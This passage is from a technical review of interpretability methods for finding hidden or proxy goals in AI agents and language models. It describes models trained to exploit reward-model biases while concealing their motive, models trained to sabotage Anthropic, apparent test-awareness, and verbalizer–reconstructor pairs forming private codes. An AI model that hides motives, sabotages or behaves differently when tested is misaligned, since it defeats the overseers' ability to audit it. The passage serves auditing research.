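A generator with freer edits can avoid this limit. In the minimax-regret experiments, a generator that could move the cheese anywhere led agents to the intended goal even when the original training levels never separated the cheese from the corner. But the people who wrote that edit already knew that the cheese's position mattered. A more neutral rule would let the generator move, remove, copy or recolour any object. This would eventually move CoinRun's coin without anyone singling it out, but it would also produce many uninformative levels. It still wouldn't make the end wall permeable, as Langosco and colleagues did to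 separate "move right" from "go to the wall", because that changes the rules of the game.

### When both agents share the proxy

The zeros for identically trained agents in the merging experiment suggest that the method raises few false alarms, but also that it can miss a proxy both agents share. Two CoinRun agents trained on ordinary levels would probably disagree only about details such as when to jump, which the filter would probably remove as noise.

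Larger panels don't necessarily help, because the scoring rule that Betten and colleagues use gives zero to any state where every agent in the panel fails. If every agent runs past a coin on a high ledge, the level gets the same score as an impossible one. Estimating the best return from past play has the same flaw, because if the agent has never collected the coin on that level, its estimated regret is zero.

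To learn what is achievable, the tester needs evidence that doesn't come from agents with the same proxy. An exact solver provides it in a small maze. In a larger game, a person could play the levels on which every agent fails.

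## Translating activations into sentences

When two agents take different paths through a level, a person still has to work out what each was heading for. Similarly, with methods for examining a network's internals, someone has to label each feature. Several newer methods avoid this labelling by training a language model to take another network's activations as input and write about them in ordinary sentences.

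### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. A query to such an oracle consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers add one activation from the target model at each placeholder, early in the oracle's own processing. If v is that activation and h is what the oracle has already computed there, the new value is

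$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target model was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that instruction. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the largest group, the oracle received activations from a short stretch of text and predicted the words just before or after it, a task that requires no labels.

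In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word that it had learned never to state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. But asking for a secret word assumes that there is one, whereas a goal search needs a question that would suit any model. Another test came close to this by always asking, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The team fine-tuned models on risky financial, bad medical or dangerous sports advice and gave the oracle the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning. An agent that read the answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with the model. This matched the earlier method of reading activation differences, which needed tuning for each model.

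An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything deep in the activations. It may recover the nearby text and answer from that, or it may already know the answer, since it is a copy of the target. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) rules out prior knowledge by training the target, but not the reader, on biographies of invented people. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version with only a person's name in the prompt and found a real but weak signal. Oracles for open models got about 14% of the facts right, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

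*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a direct test of the first route. The researchers collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both when a maths problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary figure. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 cases and never identified the missing figure. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It did better when the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the push while the model's text was still nearly unchanged and a language model reading the text did not detect it.

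### A reader that shares the behaviour

The secret-word test used oracles trained on a model without the secret. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues instead trained oracles on small models that already had an unwanted behaviour, such as a preference for Italian food, and used them to examine other models with the same behaviour. The oracles rarely reported it. An oracle trained on a model fixated on submarines detected the preference for Italian food but had trouble detecting the fixation on submarines.

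Their tentative explanation starts by splitting an activation for the input x into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

The first part, μ, is the model's average activation, and the second, δ, varies with the input. The correct answers in training depend on the input, so the oracle learns to describe δ and ignore μ. It also learns to ignore anything else that is present throughout its training but never affects an answer, such as a persistent preference.

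This makes a CoinRun agent a difficult case, because its habit of moving right is nearly always present and every competent checkpoint may share it. An oracle trained on the agent's activations could learn to leave out this habit, which is what a goal search is meant to find.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of that requirement. They used two models, both adapted from the target. The verbalizer V receives one activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error:

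$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The team reports the fraction of variance explained, 1 − 𝓛/𝔼‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

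The error can be low even when the text is unreadable, and two unmodified copies of the target model produced nonsense. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to list what a language model reading a passage must be "thinking about". A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to that style. The descriptions read like accounts of a thought process partly because the verbalizer learned to write from Claude's guesses about what a model was thinking.

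Researchers have made discoveries with this method without starting from a specific question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

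### An audit for a hidden motive

The test closest to a goal search used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model was trained on invented documents about 52 biases shared by the systems that score chatbots' answers, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. An investigating agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited scoring errors.

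Agents sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, using only conversations with the model and the autoencoder's descriptions. Agents had not reliably done this with earlier tools. The descriptions helped agents connect the model's biases to a common motive, but did not help them find significantly more biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text revealed individual biases, such as one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

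Two aspects of the set-up made this easier than searching without a prior guess. First, the team read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for this motive. The outputs of autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. Second, the model had been trained on documents about the motive, so the motive already existed in words, which would not be true of a proxy learned from rewards.

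The verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so when its descriptions named the fictional study, the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. This matters little to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the altered model either way, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained the name at that moment.

This reader came from an affected model but still revealed the behaviour, unlike the oracles that Fornasiere and colleagues tested. The motive may have left a trace that varied from token to token, in which case describing it would have helped the reconstructor rebuild the activations. Describing a constant trace would not help, because the reconstructor, like a sparse autoencoder's decoder, has a learned offset that can supply it without any words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences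 between models, which would keep a constant habit detectable if a clean reference model existed.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation well from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does. The experiments largely support this argument.

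Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false ones, such as a reference to a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

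In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to compare descriptions of an activation. The verbalizer's description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons against a version of itself with one false claim inserted. The standard error is 6.7 points, so this is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true, and any that were already false would have pulled the figure towards 50%.

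In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of these claims measurably affected how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activation from its description. The true share is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, rebuilding worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so the rebuilding score mostly reflected the description's general subject.

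Dingeto also found a worse failure in a small artificial setting where the correct description was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes in word order or phrasing. It is weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because a false claim stays false after all of these changes. A second, independently trained reconstructor would be a better check.

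Claims about what a model believes or intends matter most for a goal search and are the hardest to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions of activations which implied that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These descriptions were more common on tests than on real user traffic. They became more common when the team steered the model towards that suspicion, and generally less common when the tests were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely tracked artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. The manipulations show that the activations contain something related to testing, but not whether it is a belief.

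The team also edited descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the end of a rhyme about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into activation changes that affect the model's output. It is less direct evidence that the original description was true, since a change based on an unfounded claim might also affect the output.

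Saying that a model has a goal partly means predicting what it would do if its situation changed, and interpretability tools have shown discouraging results on such predictions. *Would this change your answer?* tested how well agents could predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, such as whether renaming two parameters in a piece of code would stop the model from misreading it. Agents given activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did no better than agents given only the transcript. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

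More training does not reliably fix this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that a small model judged the historical period of a book better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But the descriptions became less useful for this after the first 100 of 500 training steps, even as the activations were rebuilt more accurately from them. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, while using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague. This method also works only for claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes most claims about goals.

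### What a game-playing agent would need

The oracles and autoencoders above started as copies of the language model whose activations they describe. A copy of a CoinRun agent couldn't be used this way because it can't produce sentences. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several different models, so the describing model need not be a copy of the one it describes, but all of the models it describes process text.

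A closer precedent is *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), in which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen connected a general-purpose language model to Leela, a strong chess network that outputs only moves and winning chances. They left both networks unchanged and trained only the connecting layers, plus new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 types of piece. The training questions began with which pieces stood where and progressed to which captures would be possible after a series of moves. A program generated and checked every answer.

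This shows that a language model can learn to read a network that has never processed a sentence, but not that the language model can report the network's reasons. In later training, another language model and a chess engine helped the system learn to justify strong moves. The researchers judged the system by its play and the coherence of its explanations, but an explanation can be sound chess without being the reason Leela prefers the move.

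A similar reader for CoinRun could take each position in a layer's grid as one input, as the chess system does with each square. The game's internal state would provide the answers to questions about the coin, the wall and the agent's next move. As with a sparse dictionary, the training levels would have to separate the coin from the wall. Otherwise, "the coin is near" and "the end is near" would both be correct for the same activations.

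Questions about the agent's goal would still have no known answers to train the reader on. One possible source of such answers is a large set of agents whose preferences researchers have already measured, like the 298 that Brown and Young tested on pairs of coloured shapes. A reader could learn to predict those preferences from activations and then be tested on agents it had not seen. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the layers connecting the agent to the reader would have to handle agents whose internal layouts differ.

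The reader's expectations would be a particular problem in CoinRun. A language model has probably read many descriptions of platform games in which the character collects coins, so it would name the intended goal if it were guessing. Any test should therefore include one reader that receives no activations and another that receives activations from a different moment.

Another way to check a description is to test whether it is useful. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) described a chess engine's strategy in words, using its search results rather than its activations, and measured how well a player did with the description. The descriptions helped, though usually less than the engine's raw analysis. For a game-playing agent, a similar test would be to give someone only the description and ask them to predict the agent's moves on unfamiliar levels.

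## AI agents that propose and test hypotheses

A researcher who has a sentence describing an activation still has to design and run a test of it and interpret the result. An investigator agent automates this work. It is a language model with tools for examining a target model, and it uses each result to choose the next experiment.

### One pass through the loop

The investigator first collects observations, such as which inputs activate part of the target most strongly. It writes down several explanations that fit them, designs an experiment whose result should differ depending on which explanation is right, and writes code that a separate program runs. After reading the output, it drops or revises explanations, then repeats the process until one explanation seems settled or the budget runs out.

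*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a log from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent was investigating GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit, a set of components that together produce one behaviour. The component in the log is an attention head, which copies information from some earlier tokens to the current position.

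At the final "to", the head attended mainly to the person who was not giving. It put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph when Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on Ryan when Kenneth was. Its output also strongly favoured that person's name as the next word. The investigator proposed five explanations. The head might pick out the recipient of a gift, the other person in any action, the first person named in a pair, or a name at a certain position early in the text. The fifth combined the verb's meaning with the sentence's grammar.

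It then planned five experiments. One used other verbs, as in "Sarah talked to", to see whether giving mattered. Another replaced the head's output with its output on a different sentence, a technique called activation patching. A third was meant to check whether the order of the names mattered, but it couldn't because both of its sentences named the giver second, so the first person named was again the recipient. The sentences with other verbs happened to put the actor first and could have distinguished the two explanations, although they also changed the verb.

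The investigator concluded that the head finds the human name that is not the current actor and promotes it as the next word. Disabling the head lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head did not respond to companies. This is close to the published account, in which the head copies the recipient's name. The investigator also claimed that patching did not transfer particular names, which is hard to reconcile with copying. It also claimed that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but no experiment had tested this.

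### How three designs test a hypothesis

The systems differ most in what they do once the investigator has a promising answer. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an investigator for image classifiers. SAIA starts with a classifier for one concept, such as a vase, and looks for other properties that raise the classifier's score, such as flowers in the vase. It can retrieve high-scoring images from a dataset, generate new images and edit existing ones.

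When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes ten image descriptions that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten that should score low. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them. If the two averages are too close, SAIA gets the scores back and starts another round, for up to ten rounds in total. For example, SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear detector favoured educational settings. The new pictures scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its explanation.

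*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that compares competing explanations, mostly of sparse-autoencoder features. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures. Only two of these compare measured activations. Four depend on a language model's judgement, and one on how similar the texts are to the hypothesis. InterpAgent stops when the same hypothesis stays ranked first, its average rank barely improves and new texts produce no counterexamples.

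InterpAgent reports more than one explanation if distinct ones do about equally well, as an intended goal and its proxy would on familiar levels. It can also look for features to explain, but it needs prompts that someone has already sorted into groups, such as Spanish and other languages. A user with no suspicion about the goal would not know which groups to supply.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, a system that writes a plan before each test, stating its prediction, the intervention, and the result that would support or refute the hypothesis. HYVE then runs the code and chooses "support" or "refute", with instructions to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. It adds a refuted hypothesis to the prompt for the next attempt, and it allows three attempts per component.

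One such refutation came when HYVE examined how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers. An attention head attended strongly to the third number, so HYVE predicted that removing the head would sharply reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not fall. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup, needed only when two other heads were missing. Removing it together with those two caused a significant further drop in accuracy.

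### Whether the loop improves the answers

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small networks built from short programs, so the roles of their 163 components are known. HYVE had to assign each component to one of five roles and describe the whole network's task. The table gives its results with four language models, along with the accuracy of its task descriptions when it skipped testing and kept its first hypothesis.

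| Language model | Component roles correct | Task descriptions correct | Task descriptions correct without testing | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, since always choosing the most common role would score 44%. Testing improved the task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, but it gained little from testing, probably because nearly half of its code failed to run.

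The agents' accuracy on these networks did not predict their accuracy on a naturally trained one. In the Llama addition circuit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best task descriptions, got 1 right and 7 wrong because it often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it.

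The evidence for improvement is weaker elsewhere. SAIA's explanations predicted classifier scores better over successive rounds. For classifiers with a strong planted dependence, a language model comparing explanations with the true explanation chose SAIA's over each rival method's in 59 to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined explanation beat the original one-shot label for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed against four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time, so the Gemini and Claude results are about at chance and the GPT-4o mini result is below it. Some individual refinements are still convincing. One feature was originally labeled as expressions of knowledge about technology, and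 refinement revealed that it responds to informal French.

Haklay and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an agent that runs its own experiments and a single pass, in which the same language model writes its explanation from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent analysed six circuits that human researchers had already explained, making 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 for each component it analysed. A second language model then matched each method's explanations to the published ones. Both methods did fairly well, and the agent had no consistent advantage.

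Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final answers may undervalue the loop of proposing and testing hypotheses, because it gives no credit for ruling out alternatives. It can also give credit when an agent didn't investigate the network. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of their networks with no prescribed workflow. It described the task as accurately as HYVE did, at about 77%, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

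### Settling on an answer too early

An investigator that finds one true explanation may stop looking for others. Li and colleagues built ten image classifiers that each depended on two properties. Five responded only when both were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both properties in four of them. The other five responded to either property, and SAIA identified both in only one. For the detector that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA settled on traditional park benches in natural settings.

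SAIA appears to stop once it has found one property that works. This would be a serious weakness in a search for proxy goals, because a network can pursue both the intended goal and a proxy, like the maze agent that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. An investigator could correctly confirm that the agent sought cheese and never discover that it also sought the corner.

SAIA's explanations were less accurate for classifiers with unusual preferences, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language model's prior beliefs, which may narrow the range of hypotheses it considers and introduce confirmation bias.

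An agent's tools can share its biases. When Li and colleagues asked their image generator for a person wearing a tie, it nearly always produced a man, which makes it hard to tell whether a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man. They then varied the generator's bias. Their agent, SAIA, identified the dependence at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator's bias matched the detector's.

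In July 2025, Anthropic reported early fixation in an agent that looked for a model's goal and could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one transcript, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Anthropic tested the agent on the model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, which had a planted goal and had been trained to keep it secret. The agent uncovered the goal in 13% of runs.

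Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Separate runs presumably help because each can fixate on something different. If each run succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. So if the pool held ten runs or more, either the runs tended to share the same mistakes or the outer loop often failed to recognise the right answer. Recognising it is hard without knowing the goal, since a correct report may look much like several wrong ones.

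The interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning mattered most for winning. The search might help less with a proxy learned from rewards, because no text describes such a proxy. Anthropic warns that it used this same test while developing the investigator, so the success rate may not carry over to other models. But the result dates from July 2025, and an investigator built on a newer language model would probably do better.

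### Remembered answers

An AI agent can also be right because it remembers a published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the GPT-2 circuit without running any experiments, it listed the attention heads by number and gave their roles. GPT-5, which they used to grade the explanations, also recalled much of the circuit. During the analysis itself, Claude never said it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its results were imperfect, so someone reading the log would have had little reason to suspect that it remembered the circuit.

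Claude did not recognise the task of a less famous circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, but it still guessed an explanation broadly like the published one. A good guess is easier for these circuits than it would be for an unexplored network, because few circuits have published explanations and the plausible roles for their parts are limited.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the investigator relied on its experiments by mixing the real results with increasing proportions of randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain that fall. The earlier stability is harder to interpret, because the system might have been relying on memory or might have recovered the pattern despite the noise.

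The CoinRun agent's proxy goal has already been published, so a language model asked to investigate the agent might propose "it runs right" because it had read about the moved coin. Success on CoinRun would therefore be weak evidence that the model could find an unknown proxy. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by using little-known networks and leaving out the two that perform the GPT-2 task.

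Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. One attention head in another model, Pythia-160M, had the published label "previous token", but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An investigator graded against that label would have lost marks for correctly declining to use it.

Their proposed remedy needs no human answers. Two heads that do the same job should be interchangeable, so swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A head has one part that decides where to look (KQ) and another that decides what to copy (OV). Haklay and colleagues swap each part separately and measure how far the probabilities for the next word move, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

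$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The investigator's explanations sort the heads into groups with a shared function, and the distances provide a score for the grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

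$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 when a head resembles its own group much more than any other, and negative when it would fit better elsewhere. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, while the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The investigator's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, better than random in every circuit and usually below the human ones. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones.

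The score can help someone choose the best of several runs, but it measures only the grouping. An investigator that sorted every head correctly and described every group wrongly would get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues measured the swaps on 40 examples of the task for each circuit, and two components that were interchangeable on those examples could differ on other inputs.

### Whether an investigator can confirm its own hypothesis

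The case for trusting an investigator's verdict is that the result comes from the target model. HYVE's first hypothesis failed because Llama's accuracy did not fall as HYVE had predicted. An agent learns something when its risky prediction fails, whoever proposed the hypothesis.

Writing down the expected result before a test prevents an investigator from reinterpreting a failure afterwards, but the investigator can still choose a prediction that rival hypotheses share. In one of HYVE's networks, a head computes the running share of "x" tokens by averaging evenly over earlier positions. HYVE proposed that the head computes this share by attending mainly to the "x" positions, then planned to disable the head and see whether the running share became less accurate. It would become less accurate under either explanation, so the test could show that the head was needed but not that HYVE's explanation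 was wrong.

If the investigator also judges the result and decides when to stop, the same wrong belief can shape the hypothesis, the test and the interpretation of the outcome. Trying again until something passes raises the chance of a false finding, even if every test is fair.

SAIA partly separates the roles. The copy that writes the test images works from the conclusion, and the classifier's scores are the first measure of success. However, the copy is the same language model as the investigator, so it probably has the same blind spots, and the investigator sees the scores before it tries again. A test on material from another source is stronger. SAIA had concluded that a pedestrian detector relied on crosswalks and that the image model CLIP recognised teachers by their classrooms, and Li and colleagues then tested both conclusions on photographs. The detector's average score was 0.49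 for photographs that fitted the explanation and 0.07 for those that did not, a wider gap than in the generated images. For CLIP, the gap was 0.02 in photographs, down from 0.05 in generated images.

In CoinRun, a test like SAIA's could reject the hypothesis that the network seeks the coin by comparing levels with and without a coin. To reject the hypothesis that it seeks the end wall, the investigator would need a tool that changes the wall, and a reason to use that tool after the hypothesis had already passed on every level the investigator could build without it.

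Having a separate agent judge an investigator's hypothesis is cleaner than having the investigator judge its own. Anthropic's 2025 work included a second agent that builds a test for a behaviour researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Such an agent could test the claim in an investigator's final report without seeing the reasoning behind it. Anthropic developed the two agents for different jobs and does not report combining them this way.

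In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an auditing agent work together to examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. An investigator that flagged every model would also have caught all three saboteurs, so the harmless models were needed to check for false alarms. With only two of them, the false-alarm rate remains very uncertain, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

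## False discoveries in open-ended searches

An investigator agent that names several candidate objectives is more likely to name the right one by luck. Suppose a guess made without looking at the model has a 5% chance of coming close enough for a grader to accept it. The chance that at least one of k independent guesses does so is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which is 40% for ten guesses and 64% for twenty. *A Guideline to Univariate Statistical Analysis for LC/MS-Based Untargeted Metabolomics-Derived Data* gives the same formula for studies that measure thousands of molecules in a sample. To hold the chance of a lucky match at 5% over ten guesses, the grader would have to be strict enough that each guess had only about a 0.5% chance.

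Real guesses are rarely independent. Ten versions of one idea are hardly more likely to be right by luck than a single guess, while ten guesses chosen to cover different possibilities could have up to a 50% chance. Some tests on AuditBench's models use ten-guess scoring, and the resulting success rates mean little until someone measures how often guesses would succeed by luck alone.

A search through the features of a sparse autoencoder has the same problem on a much larger scale, because every feature it tests is a guess.

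### One test per feature

Suppose a researcher has two sets of game levels, one where an agent behaved oddly and one where it didn't, and wants to know which features differ between them. For each feature, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no relation to the behaviour. A common rule is to accept a feature when p is below 0.05. The test's power is the probability of accepting a feature that is related to the behaviour.

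Take a dictionary of 65,536 features, ten of which relate to the goal, and a test with 80% power. The expected numbers of hits are

$$\text{false: } 65{,}526 \times 0.05 \approx 3{,}276, \qquad \text{true: } 10 \times 0.8 = 8$$

Only about one hit in 410 is real. Starting with the strongest hits helps only partly, because the real ones would still be scattered among hundreds of false ones. A feature that the test detects with 80% power has a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. About 330 unrelated features would show a larger difference than that by chance.

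### What the corrections cost

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Here a feature needs a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a difference of 4.94 standard errors instead of 1.96. The chance of any false hit in the whole search is then at most 5%.

The price is that the test misses nearly everything. Its power falls from 80% to 1.6%, and the search has about an 85% chance of finding none of the ten real features. Lazzeroni and Ray (2012), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, report similar losses for genome scans, with power falling to 1.8% for 50,000 tests and 1.3% for 100,000. They also give the factor by which the data must grow to restore the original power. For 80% power it is

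$$m = \left(\frac{z + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2$$

where z is the number of standard errors that a difference must exceed after the correction. With z = 4.94, m is about 4.3.

The first few tests account for most of the extra data that a search needs. Lazzeroni and Ray calculate that ten tests need 70% more data than one test, but ten million need only 13% more than one million. By the same formula, searching ten layers of a network instead of one would take only about 15% more data.

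The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure pursues a looser aim. It allows some false hits but limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, to a chosen level q. The researcher sorts all m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the k features with the smallest p-values. A feature that would be the only finding faces the Bonferroni cutoff, but the tenth feature on the list faces a cutoff ten times looser. The procedure therefore helps most when there are many real features to find.

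The table gives the expected hits in three cases, assuming independent tests. The first two cases have ten real features and the third has 1,000. In each case a single uncorrected test on the original data has 80% power.

| Rule | Ten real features | Ten real features, 4.3 times the data | 1,000 real features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 real, 3,276 false | 10 real, 3,276 false | 800 real, 3,227 false |
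| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.16 real, 0.05 false | 8 real, 0.05 false | 16 real, 0.05 false |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 0.18 real, 0.07 false | 9 real, 0.5 false | 147 real, 8 false |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds about nine times as many affected features as Bonferroni when a goal is spread over many features. It is barely better than Bonferroni when a goal affects only a few features, each slightly, and finding those features requires more data.

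Features in a dictionary are not independent, particularly where one concept has split into several features. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* explains that Bonferroni is then stricter than necessary, and that dividing by the effective number of independent tests recovers some power. The gain is modest, for the reason Lazzeroni and Ray give. Even if the dictionary held only 512 independent tests, the search would need two-thirds as much data as with the full Bonferroni correction.

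### Fake copies of features

The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate without calculating p-values. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without looking at the label to be predicted. A single model then tries to predict the label from the real features and the copies together. If β is the weight the model gives a feature and β̃ the weight it gives the copy, the feature's score is

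$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An unrelated feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many unrelated features win by at least t. The researcher picks the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and reports every feature with a score of t or more.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, but the method needs more examples than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activity. Of these, 129 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 or fewer should be false.

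This method improves on picking features that look relevant, but it would be hard to use in a search for an unknown goal because it needs a labelled target, and someone who doesn't yet know what the model does wrong can't supply one. The cut to 512 features discarded 98% of the dictionary, starting with the rarest and weakest. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this may lose rare but important features, and that the method finds association, not cause.

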